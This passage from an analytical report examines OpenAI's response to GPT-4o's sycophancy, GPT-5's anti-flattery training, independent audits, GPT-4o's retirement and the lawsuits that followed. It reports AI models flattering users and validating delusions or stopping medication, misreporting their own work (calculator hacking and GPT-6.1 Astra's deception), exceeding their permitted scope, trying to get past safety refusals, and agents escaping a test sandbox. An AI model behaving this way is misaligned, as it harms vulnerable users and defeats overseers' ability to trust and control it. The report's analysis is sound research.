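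Even so, the method would have suited the HH problem well, because it could have used real messages to compare HH's praise with GG's. Flattery is common enough to measure with a few thousand messages, whereas a behaviour that occurs three times in 100,000 replies requires a much larger sample.

The method also includes an automated search for faults nobody has listed. Using it on older data, the researchers found calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. This is only one fairly common fault, found in hindsight, but it suggests that OpenAI could discover strange new behavior before users do.

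OpenAI called the GPT-5.4 forecasts a pilot. If the forecasts had shown a larger deterioration in the most safety-relevant categories, the company would have investigated further and been more cautious in its assessment. It did not name a rate that would have stopped the launch.

### The missing sycophancy scores

Sycophancy is not among the 20 behaviours in the forecasts. OpenAI had published sycophancy scores for GPT-5 in August 2025, so it did build a test after the rollback. But the baseline safety results for GPT-5.4 have no section on sycophancy, though they cover jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), health, bias and accidental data loss. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for OpenAI's new flagship model, also has no section on sycophancy in its chapters on safety, health, hallucination and alignment.

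OpenAI may still run the test without publishing the result. A harmless explanation would be that recent models nearly always pass. OpenAI has dropped other tests because recent models score too highly, including two old tests for prompt injection (hidden instructions in material a model reads), as it explains in the GPT-6 Astra card. It gives no such explanation for sycophancy in those chapters.

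The emotional-reliance and mental-health tests cover the most dangerous kinds of validation, and the deception tests check whether a model misreports its own work. A model could pass all of them while agreeing with users' mistakes and calling their mediocre business plans brilliant. Many of these tests look for breaches of safety policy, which ordinary flattery does not breach, although the Model Spec forbids it. OpenAI's blocking tests in April 2025 also did not check for ordinary flattery.

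Outsiders could fill part of the gap without OpenAI's private records. Researchers with access to two successive models could have both answer messages from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and compare how much the answers flatter the user. When Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, the average error ratio was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data.

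### Testers, volunteers and lasting satisfaction

OpenAI does not publish its launch reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether testers have more influence than they had over HH, the April update, though later updates occasionally offer a clue. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March 2026, promising better tone and conversational flow, and observed that such qualities "don't always show up in benchmarks". Thirteen days later it issued an update to reduce teasers like "You'll never believe…", which encourage people to keep chatting. If these teasers were common, an experienced tester would almost certainly have noticed them. Either the testers missed them, or OpenAI launched the model anyway and corrected it later.

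An alpha phase for ordinary users would be easier to see from outside, but the release notes up to August 2026 do not mention one. OpenAI had planned it only for some cases, so this does not prove that the company broke its promise. Volunteers might have helped with HH because they could have explained what bothered them instead of just clicking thumbs up or down. They would probably also have been more enthusiastic and experienced than most users, and less likely to be fooled by flattery.

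OpenAI has published even less about long-term satisfaction. It cut thinking time in January 2026, which shows that it still adjusts defaults to what users seem to prefer, though it says it also weighs answer quality. Han and colleagues' data on returning users suggest that a longer-term measure might still reward flattery.

OpenAI has clearly kept only one of its promises, which was to offer a choice of personalities. Users can select a base style and adjust traits such as warmth. This helps people who disliked HH's manner, but someone who enjoys praise can now ask for more warmth, and the setting includes no warning when the praise is undeserved. OpenAI also has more to test, because a habit that training rewards in one personality can spread beyond it, as happened with the goblins.

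### The withheld release of GPT-6.1 Astra

The best evidence that OpenAI will stop a launch over a model's behaviour came in September 2026. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* cites a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September that the company had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was meant for ChatGPT and the coding product Codex, and could do more complex work without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend.

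GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in an evaluation of deception and another of "scope authorization", according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. It sometimes misreported what it had or had not done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

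OpenAI has not said which tests these were, but the GPT-6 Astra card describes similar ones. In one, a second model blocks an action as unsafe, and evaluators check whether the tested model tries to get around the refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried in 5% of trials and GPT-6 Astra in none. In another, the model hits a barrier such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way past it in 64% of trials and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with that result, so it did not require a perfect score, but it has not published what score would stop a launch.

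OpenAI gave up a more persistent model on the eve of its annual developer conference because the model behaved worse in other ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is finished. Jain said it was difficult to make a model push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope.

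The decision fits the wording of the 2 May commitment, which named deception as a blocking concern. But it was easier to justify than withholding HH would have been, because tests had measured the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas HH had good results and a few uneasy testers. The harder part of the promise was to stop a launch on qualitative signals when the numbers looked good, and nothing reported about GPT-6.1 Astra shows OpenAI doing that.

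More recent events may also explain the decision better than the 2025 reforms do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then began requiring Astra models to pass alignment evaluations before employees could use them widely as coding agents. On 20 September, another agent got around network restrictions during training, and OpenAI paused training and other work with its most capable models. OpenAI said this agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Still, that month would have been an especially bad time to release a model that exceeded its permissions.

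OpenAI was also under outside pressure. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* notes that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight. The lessons of HH may still have influenced the decision to cancel, but Jain's reported comments do not mention them, and the faults she described could have stopped the release even without the April 2025 update.

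Jain told the Journal that OpenAI would look for the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that she also said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. The faulty model had not reached users, so OpenAI could investigate without a rollback.

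## GPT-5, the return of GPT-4o and its retirement

Versions of GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default for 100 days after the rollback. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company trained this family of models to be less sycophantic.

### Training GPT-5 to flatter less

A fast model called gpt-5-main took over GPT-4o's role, alongside a slower one, gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers. To reduce sycophancy, OpenAI scored the models' answers for flattery in conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, and made that score part of the reward in training. A flattering answer could now lose reward even if users would have given it a thumbs-up. Shapira and colleagues later proposed a similar penalty.

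OpenAI did not disclose how much weight this signal had, who or what assigned the scores, or whether it had dropped the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. User preferences still influenced the product. OpenAI trained the router, which chooses the GPT-5 model that answers, partly on how often users preferred a response and when they switched models.

OpenAI measured the result in two ways. Offline, it used a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and were likely to draw a bad response. In early A/B tests, it took a random sample of replies to real users and estimated how many were sycophantic.

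| Model | Offline score (lower is better) | Sycophantic replies in early A/B tests, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 | – |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 | 69% fewer for free users, 75% fewer for paid users |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 | Not reported |

The A/B figures matter more, because in April OpenAI had used such tests to find out whether people liked HH and had not counted how often it flattered them. But OpenAI reported only how much the rate fell from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main, not the rate itself. For free users, a fall from 10% of replies to about 3% would produce the same figure as a fall from 30% to about 9%. The offline score is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI did not explain whether 0.145 is a share of answers or an average severity. It also did not separate unearned praise from agreement with false claims, so one may have fallen much more than the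 other.

OpenAI also did not say whether it used the same scoring method for training and testing. If it did, the results could overstate the improvement. For example, if 10 replies in 100 were flattering and the grader detected 8 of them, training might cut those 8 to 2 but leave the 2 it missed unchanged. The measured fall would be 75%, but flattering replies would have fallen by only 60%, from 10 to 4. That would still be a real improvement, but confirming it would require a different grader.

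The scores did not cover emotional dependency or other forms of distress, which OpenAI said were hard to measure, partly because they appeared to be rare.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5, partly to spare people a confusing menu of models. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period. Once an account received GPT-5, the old models disappeared, and existing GPT-4o conversations opened in GPT-5. Software developers could still use GPT-4o in their own programs through OpenAI's API.

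The company badly misjudged how some users would react. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculated that GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, longer than any other ChatGPT model in a comparison that excluded the original. During the GPT-5 launch demonstration, OpenAI had asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Protesters used the hashtag #Keep4o, and on 8 August Altman promised on Reddit to bring the model back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it in their menu again. Altman added that OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" if it ever did retire the model.

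Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for work and 27% an emotional attachment to it; 6% expressed both. One person called the model a partner in their creative business and said losing it without notice was a huge blow. Another wrote about a companion they had named Rui: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English reactions, describes a Japanese user who cried all morning over losing something like a friend.

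Many posts also objected to how OpenAI had made the change. Of the posts that explicitly mentioned losing a choice, 31% demanded rights such as consent or a say in decisions, compared with 15% of the rest. Posts about lost choice were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. This suggests a notice period might have prevented some of the anger but would probably have done less for people mourning a companion. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using a protest hashtag, so they show what protesters cared about but not how many ChatGPT users agreed.

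It is harder to establish what these users had lost. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran 14 scripted emotional conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, a smaller model in the new family. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 out of 10 for empathy and GPT-5-mini averaged 8.83, too close to distinguish. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but somewhat worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70).

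This is weak evidence that the protesters were mistaken. The researchers scored the answers with their own automated product and tested the models through the API, and nearly all the empathy scores were close to the maximum. A standard measure of empathy may also miss what people valued, such as a familiar style or the feeling that the model knew them. The protesters were better placed than the researchers to judge whether GPT-5 felt different to them, even if they were wrong about why.

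### Why attachment made correction harder

When the loudest users wanted OpenAI to withdraw the GPT-4o update in April, doing so also reduced the risk to vulnerable people. In August, the loudest users wanted GPT-4o back, although it was riskier than GPT-5, its replacement. OpenAI restored it, despite having written about a week earlier that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. GPT-4o had also just scored nearly three times as high as GPT-5 for sycophancy in OpenAI's own offline test.

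HH had been the default for only a few days, and most people who disliked it were glad to get a familiar version back. By August, some people had built working habits, daily routines or what they regarded as friendships around GPT-4o, and they wanted that particular model rather than a more capable one. Lai argues that people who see a companion as inseparable from one company's model cannot simply take it elsewhere, so protest is their main way to get it back.

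GPT-4o's sycophancy made it risky but was also part of its appeal. According to the Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima, people who loved the model said it affirmed their feelings when they needed it. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, credited it with talking him out of a suicide attempt, helping him manage chronic pain and encouraging him to repair his relationship with his parents. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist, said her AI persona had made her more confident, and feared that removing GPT-4o could lead to suicides.

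Nobody can tell from such accounts what would have happened without the model, but that is also true of many accounts of harm. Such accounts are still a good reason to treat removing a model as a risk, especially without warning. Willison cites the researcher Casey Fiesler, who called the issue ethically complicated. ChatGPT should be more careful with life advice, but people who already rely on it may suffer if that support suddenly disappears.

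Attachment can also make it harder for people to judge a model. In April, people had exposed HH's sycophancy by testing it with absurd ideas or comparing it with another chatbot. Someone who sees a model as a friend has less reason to test it and may find a more critical successor cold. The model's replies can reinforce the attachment. *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that GPT-4o, after its return, told a user that it too had "felt the break".

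OpenAI then tried to keep GPT-4o available while replacing it in the riskiest moments. On 2 September, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025) that it would send some sensitive conversations to reasoning models. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September, Turley confirmed that OpenAI was testing the system, which could switch models for a single message and would name the active model only when asked. This was a sensible way to reduce danger, but people who had wanted GPT-4o back for emotional conversations could now lose it during those conversations, and many reacted strongly.

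### The October update

On 3 October OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default GPT-5 model to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by writing ideal answers, rating the models' answers or advising on policy. OpenAI reported on 27 October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), that the model now gave 65–80% fewer answers that fell short of the company's standards.

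| Subject | Fewer poor answers than GPT-5 of 15 August, in real use | Fewer poor answers than GPT-4o, in difficult cases judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusion | 65% | 39% (677 answers) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (630 answers) |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% (507 answers) |

The headline figure of 65–80% compares the update with the earlier version of GPT-5, so it should not be read as progress since GPT-4o. The clinicians found a smaller improvement over GPT-4o. The two columns can't be combined to compare the August model with GPT-4o, because one comes from estimates of ordinary traffic and the other from deliberately difficult cases. If they did measure the same thing, the first row would mean that GPT-5 had given about 74% more poor answers in August than GPT-4o, which illustrates why the choice of baseline matters.

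The clinicians' judgments are stronger evidence than an automated grader's alone, but the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, and OpenAI organised the review. The company also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million people out of 800 million weekly users. OpenAI warned that such rare cases are hard to count and that its estimates could change considerably.

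### An independent audit

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5 reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o. The researchers, most of them at Princeton University, took 14 opening messages on subjects such as conspiracies, signs of mania and pseudoscience from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench. Another language model, Kimi K2, then played a trusting user for 20 turns. The researchers ran each conversation with GPT-4o and GPT-5, in both ChatGPT and the API, for a total of 56 conversations. Research assistants copied the messages into ChatGPT by hand.

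Two assistants graded each answer, marking every instance of eight behaviours and rating its strength from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total strength per turn for six of the behaviours.

| Behaviour | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | GPT-5 in ChatGPT | GPT-4o via API | GPT-5 via API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.66 | 0.78 | 1.98 | 0.77 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.57 | 1.06 | 6.59 | 1.02 |
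| Escalating the emotion or story | 1.73 | 0.28 | 3.01 | 0.11 |
| Harmful advice | 0.44 | 0.14 | 1.12 | 0.06 |
| Pushback | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| Referral to outside help | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 1.50 |

In ChatGPT, sycophancy fell by 53% and reinforcement of delusions by 70%. The audit therefore supports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 was an improvement, although sycophancy fell by less than the 69–75% in the company's own tests. The figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI sampled ordinary replies while Kirgis and colleagues chose conversations likely to go wrong.

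GPT-5 improved mainly by doing less harm. Its pushback score in ChatGPT was only 0.13 higher than GPT-4o's, a difference smaller than its statistical uncertainty, and it still flattered the simulated user more than it challenged them. The researchers describe its score of 0.78 per turn as nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. This is a slight overstatement, because the score adds up strength ratings of at least 1 for each instance. The number of instances per turn is therefore at most 0.78, and lower if any was rated above 1.

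GPT-4o suggested outside help most often around the fourth turn and less often later, while GPT-5 suggested it more often as the conversation went on. GPT-5's pattern is safer for someone who is becoming more deluded, but the difference does not show in the two models' averages, which are nearly equal.

OpenAI's new routing system could partly explain the large difference between GPT-4o in ChatGPT and GPT-4o through the API. If ChatGPT sent some of the sensitive messages to GPT-5, the results for GPT-4o would include some of GPT-5's answers, and the audit would understate the difference between the two models. Kirgis and colleagues mention routing among several possible causes but could not test it.

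They also compared their API results from early October with a test of the same 14 prompts in mid-August. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. OpenAI's 3 October update could explain this, though the researchers did not identify the cause. If it does, much of the improvement on delusions came two months after GPT-5's launch.

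The audit was small, and its graders often disagreed, especially about sycophancy, where their ratings had a correlation of only 0.21 (1 would be perfect agreement). The overall result is more reliable than that suggests, because the models ranked in the same order whichever grader the researchers used, including an automated one. The audit used only invented users and did not test ChatGPT's memory.

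Other outside tests had similar results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but unable to recognise harmful patterns over a long conversation. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found clear improvement in simulated crises, but the model was still weak when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. OpenAI later developed summaries to help the model recognise danger that builds up over time, but at first limited this work to self-harm and harm to others.

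### Competition and the "Code Orange"

In mid-October, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax restrictions. He promised a version of ChatGPT with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o. OpenAI published the results of its October update about two weeks later.

That month Turley also sent all employees an urgent message declaring a "Code Orange". According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

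Return visits had helped HH win in April, and OpenAI was again treating usage as a central goal while some users complained that the safer model was cold. The risk was that staff would again find it easier to measure whether people came back than whether the answers were good for them. Nothing reported about the memo shows that Turley wanted the flattery back, and a company can make a chatbot warmer, faster or more useful without making it less candid.

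Questions about GPT-4o dominated a live Q&A in late October. Altman said that "some users really love" the model and that it was causing others harm they did not want. He promised to keep it available to paying adults, at least for now, and said he hoped OpenAI would eventually build models that people liked more.

### Retirement in February 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that feedback from people who preferred the model had shaped its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more control over warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The 15 days' notice was more than users had received in August 2025, but it fell short of the "plenty of notice" Altman had promised.

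The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could use it. By then only paying customers had access, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. If, say, one ChatGPT user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those able to choose GPT-4o. The Journal estimated that 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people. Still, most paying customers had evidently switched to other models, and OpenAI had a reasonable case for not maintaining an old one indefinitely.

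OpenAI also had a reason that it left out of the announcement. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials had said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm and wanted to move users to safer models. This is compatible with the public explanation, because falling use meant that removing a model the company already considered risky would affect fewer people. The officials' concern also suggests that routing sensitive messages to other models had not fully reassured OpenAI.

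More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Some thought the date, the day before Valentine's Day, was a cruel joke on users who had romantic relationships with the model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that people were partly objecting to the successor's comparatively cold personality, so the option to adjust its warmth had not satisfied everyone.

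According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. Developers kept access to GPT-4o through the API, but not to the version most recently used in ChatGPT. Wu reports that OpenAI removed that version from the API on 17 February, and that the newest fixed version still available in the API dates from November 2024, before both the March and April updates.

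## Evidence of harm and the legal claims

Shortly before OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against the company. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the lawsuits concern ChatGPT users who killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed another person.

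Almost nothing ties a known case to HH, the April 2025 update, although the connection is easy to make because OpenAI itself called that version of GPT-4o sycophantic. HH lasted less than a week, and GPT-4o could have harmed people during its 21 months in ChatGPT without much of that harm coming from HH. The evidence about GPT-4o is worrying but incomplete. Experiments support the general claim that sycophantic answers can be harmful, and that claim does not depend on GPT-4o having caused any particular death.

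### An experiment on misplaced agreement

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) tested whether people do worse at a task when a chatbot agrees with their mistakes. The researchers asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to improve two programs, one for predicting people's income and one for predicting wine quality. Each program contained four planted errors. Every student used both a chatbot that went along with their misconceptions and one that corrected them, so the researchers could compare each student's results under the two conditions.

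Both chatbots received the same information. A separate model read each message, inferred what the student believed and checked it against the solutions. It then passed any misconceptions to the chatbot, which either endorsed or corrected them. The researchers designed the chatbots to behave alike when a student had made no mistake and to keep a similar tone throughout.

Students corrected fewer of their misconceptions and improved the programs significantly less with the agreeable chatbot than with the corrective one. They relied too heavily on unhelpful answers in 47.4% of interactions with the agreeable chatbot, compared with 3% with the corrective one. Yet they rated the two equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% noticed no difference between them.

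The contrast is probably larger than it would be between two commercial chatbots, because one chatbot was built to endorse mistakes and the other used a model with access to the solutions. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since there were only 24 participants. But the direction is plausible, because a beginner who isn't corrected has little reason to try something else.

This result also bears on how OpenAI tested HH. Students did worse with the agreeable chatbot but rated it the same as the other one, so ratings alone would not have revealed the problem. Users in OpenAI's A/B test, however, preferred HH. HH's lavish praise may explain the difference, since Bo and colleagues studied agreement and deliberately left out flattery.

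A machine-learning exercise has correct answers and no emotional stakes, so it is weak evidence about how someone would respond when asking a chatbot about a break-up or a delusion. Research on those situations often measures only what the chatbot writes. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *State of Florida v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) cites a study by the psychiatrist Andrew Clark of how chatbots respond to simulated distressed teenagers. In 90% of cases, the chatbots supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month without human contact. That is a dangerous answer, but the study can't show how often a real teenager would follow the advice.

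Florida also cites a randomised study in which people who consulted AI about medical symptoms were no better at identifying the problem than people who did not. This study comes closer to measuring an effect on users, but many kinds of error besides sycophancy could explain the result. Together, the studies make it likely that sycophantic answers harm some people, but they don't establish how often this happens or how serious the harm usually is.

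### Case counts and prevalence estimates

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. In other conversations they describe, ChatGPT assured a mother in Maine that she could contact spirits. It told a recruiter in Toronto that he had discovered mathematics powerful enough to bring down the internet, and urged him to alert national security agencies.

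In these replies, ChatGPT encouraged the false belief and, in the recruiter's case, suggested acting on it, which is evidence that it played a part in the person's illness. The person may still have been vulnerable beforehand, and nobody can rerun the conversation with a more sceptical model to see whether they would have become ill anyway. Reporters look for striking cases, and families may come forward after reading about others, so the number of reported cases cannot show how common these crises are.

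The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, has compiled roughly 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was the default model in the most popular chatbot for 15 months, so most cases would probably involve it even if every model were equally dangerous. The audit by Kirgis and colleagues is better evidence that GPT-4o was riskier than other models, because they gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same opening messages and found that GPT-4o reinforced delusions far more.

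OpenAI's own estimates cover many more people. After GPT-5's release, its safety staff analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people. The 0.15% estimate for heightened emotional attachment came from the same analysis.

These are not counts of people whom ChatGPT harmed. A person can have a manic episode for reasons unrelated to the chatbot and write to it during the episode. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to know how many similar people show the same signs without using it. Small errors also matter greatly at such low rates. If the method wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 2,000, false alarms would account for about 400,000 of the 560,000. The method would also miss anyone whose messages gave no sign of their condition. Because the sample dates from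 after GPT-5's release, it does not measure how often these signs appeared when GPT-4o was the default.

Some mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk. They were especially concerned about people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population. Among 800 million users, that would be 40 to 120 million people. This estimates how many might be susceptible, so it does not contradict OpenAI's much smaller figure for how many showed signs of a crisis.

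No comparable figures exist for the spring of 2025, because OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. OpenAI quickly learned of the flattery from complaints on social media, but people experiencing delusions were unlikely to report them.

GPT-4o therefore probably contributed to serious harm in some cases. Transcripts show it validating dangerous ideas, and in the audit a different model validated such ideas much less. Nobody has shown whether GPT-4o changed the overall rate of psychosis or suicide among its users, or by how much. Some people also credit it with helping them through a crisis, and any estimate of its total effect would have to include them.

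### The known cases and the dates of HH

The best-known case cannot have resulted from the update's general release, because Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, 13 days before the first users received it. Reuters' *OpenAI, Altman sued over ChatGPT's role in California teen's suicide* (2025) confirms the date and reports that, according to his parents' lawsuit, he had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months.

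Accounts differ on when those conversations began. The Times gives March 2025. In the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, the parents allege that he told ChatGPT in late autumn 2024 that he found the thought of suicide calming, and that they discussed it more specifically from January. On either account, the conversations began before OpenAI released even the March version, GG. OpenAI has not published the dates of HH's A/B trial, so a few people may have used it before 24 April, but that could not explain conversations from months earlier.

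Other prominent cases also fall outside the few days when HH was in general use.

| Case | Relevant dates | Relation to HH |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | Died 11 April 2025 | 13 days before the release began |
| Florida State University shooting | 17 April 2025 | One week before the release began |
| Austin Gordon | Died after GPT-4o's return in August 2025 | More than three months after the rollback |
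| Bowen Wan | Died in February 2026 | More than nine months after the rollback |

These dates do not rule out every contribution from HH. Wan had used ChatGPT since 2023 and may have used HH during those days in April. HH's replies would also have stayed in users' chat histories, where the restored model could read them if a user continued the same chat. But in these cases the plaintiffs' most serious allegations concern conversations with other versions.

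HH probably accounts for few of the crises that reporters have found, because it was in use for only about four days. That is 3% of the 133 days between the March update and GPT-5 replacing GPT-4o as the default. If 50 crises had begun at random times during that period, one or two would have begun under HH. If HH had been five times as dangerous per day as the other versions, the expected number would be about seven. These estimates are rough, since the real crises need not have been spread so evenly and many developed over weeks.

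OpenAI may have better evidence in the records of its A/B test. If it assigned users to HH or the older model at random, as companies normally do in such tests, it could now compare signs of distress in the two groups' conversations. Suppose these signs appeared in 0.07% of users with the old model and 0.10% with HH. With 100,000 users in each group, the standard error of the difference would be

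SE = √(0.0007 / 100,000 + 0.0010 / 100,000) ≈ 0.00013

The difference of 0.0003 would be about 2.3 standard errors, which chance alone would rarely produce. With 10,000 users in each group, it would be only 0.7 standard errors, too small to distinguish from chance. So OpenAI could use the trial to answer the question if the trial was large enough and the company kept the conversations. It has not published such a comparison.

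Claims that GPT-4o helped users are also hard to tie to a particular version by date. Brandon Estrella, who credits GPT-4o with talking him out of a suicide attempt, told the Wall Street Journal that it happened one night in April, so he could have been talking to HH or to the version before or after it.

### Lawsuits by users and families

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) contains seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, one over ChatGPT's design and the other over a lack of warnings. For these, the family would have to prove that ChatGPT was defective, but not that OpenAI was careless. Two negligence claims allege that OpenAI was careless in designing ChatGPT and in failing to warn users. The other three are for unfair business practices, wrongful death, and harms that Adam could have sued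 over himself had he lived.

In the amended complaint, the parents allege that his death was "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" and followed from deliberate design choices. They say OpenAI built features into GPT-4o to make people dependent on it, including "heightened sycophancy", memory and human-like mannerisms. They also allege that OpenAI weakened its rules on 12 February 2025 by removing suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. OpenAI published the revised Model Spec, which contained its rule against sycophancy, on the same day.

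The Times reports that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis hotline to Adam, but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended. A court may therefore have to decide whether those suggestions were adequate when other replies undermined them.

Seven more suits followed in California in early November 2025. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*, the plaintiffs argued that OpenAI had released GPT-4o without adequate safety measures. They wanted it to end conversations about self-harm and alert a user's emergency contacts. Some plaintiffs in the wider litigation are survivors, including Jacob Irwin, who is suing on his own behalf (Tech Justice Law Project, *Irwin v. OpenAI Amended Complaint*, 2025).

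Thirteen cases were consolidated in February 2026 so that one court could manage them together, but this does not decide whether any of the allegations are true. People have kept filing new cases. *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* (Redmond, 2026) describes a suit filed on 5 March on behalf of a 49-year-old Pennsylvania woman who attributes severe psychiatric illness to prolonged use of ChatGPT. In June, Kristie Carrier sued over the death of Alice Carrier, making the same seven kinds of claim as the Raines (Tech Justice Law Project, *Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint*, 2026).

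Some plaintiffs never used the chatbot themselves. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports on a woman who alleges that GPT-4o encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false psychological reports about her, which he allegedly sent to her family, colleagues and clients. If this is true, his approval of the model's answers would not measure the harm to her.

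On 27 October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged her to stop her medication without medical supervision and to hide this from her doctors. Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026) reports that the New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 of the messages between her and ChatGPT. She had expressed concern about reducing the drug at least 158 times, and the chatbot repeatedly supported her decision to reduce it. The review gives some independent support to the family's account of the model's behaviour, but a court has yet to decide whether that behaviour caused her death.

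The allegation resembles a test from April 2025, in which HH congratulated someone posing as a user who had stopped taking medication. Wan was using GPT-4o long after the rollback, so if her parents are right, the model was still prone to this kind of failure after HH was removed.

### Investigations and lawsuits by governments

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional" chatbot answers. They cited at least six deaths to which chatbots had allegedly contributed. They treated sycophancy as a problem across the industry, not only in one faulty version of ChatGPT.

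Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. The state accuses the company of deceiving consumers about ChatGPT's safety and of creating a public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably endangers or interferes with the public. Florida has also opened a criminal investigation over the Florida State University shooting, in which a gunman killed two people. According to the Florida Attorney General's Office, prosecutors had reviewed the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT.

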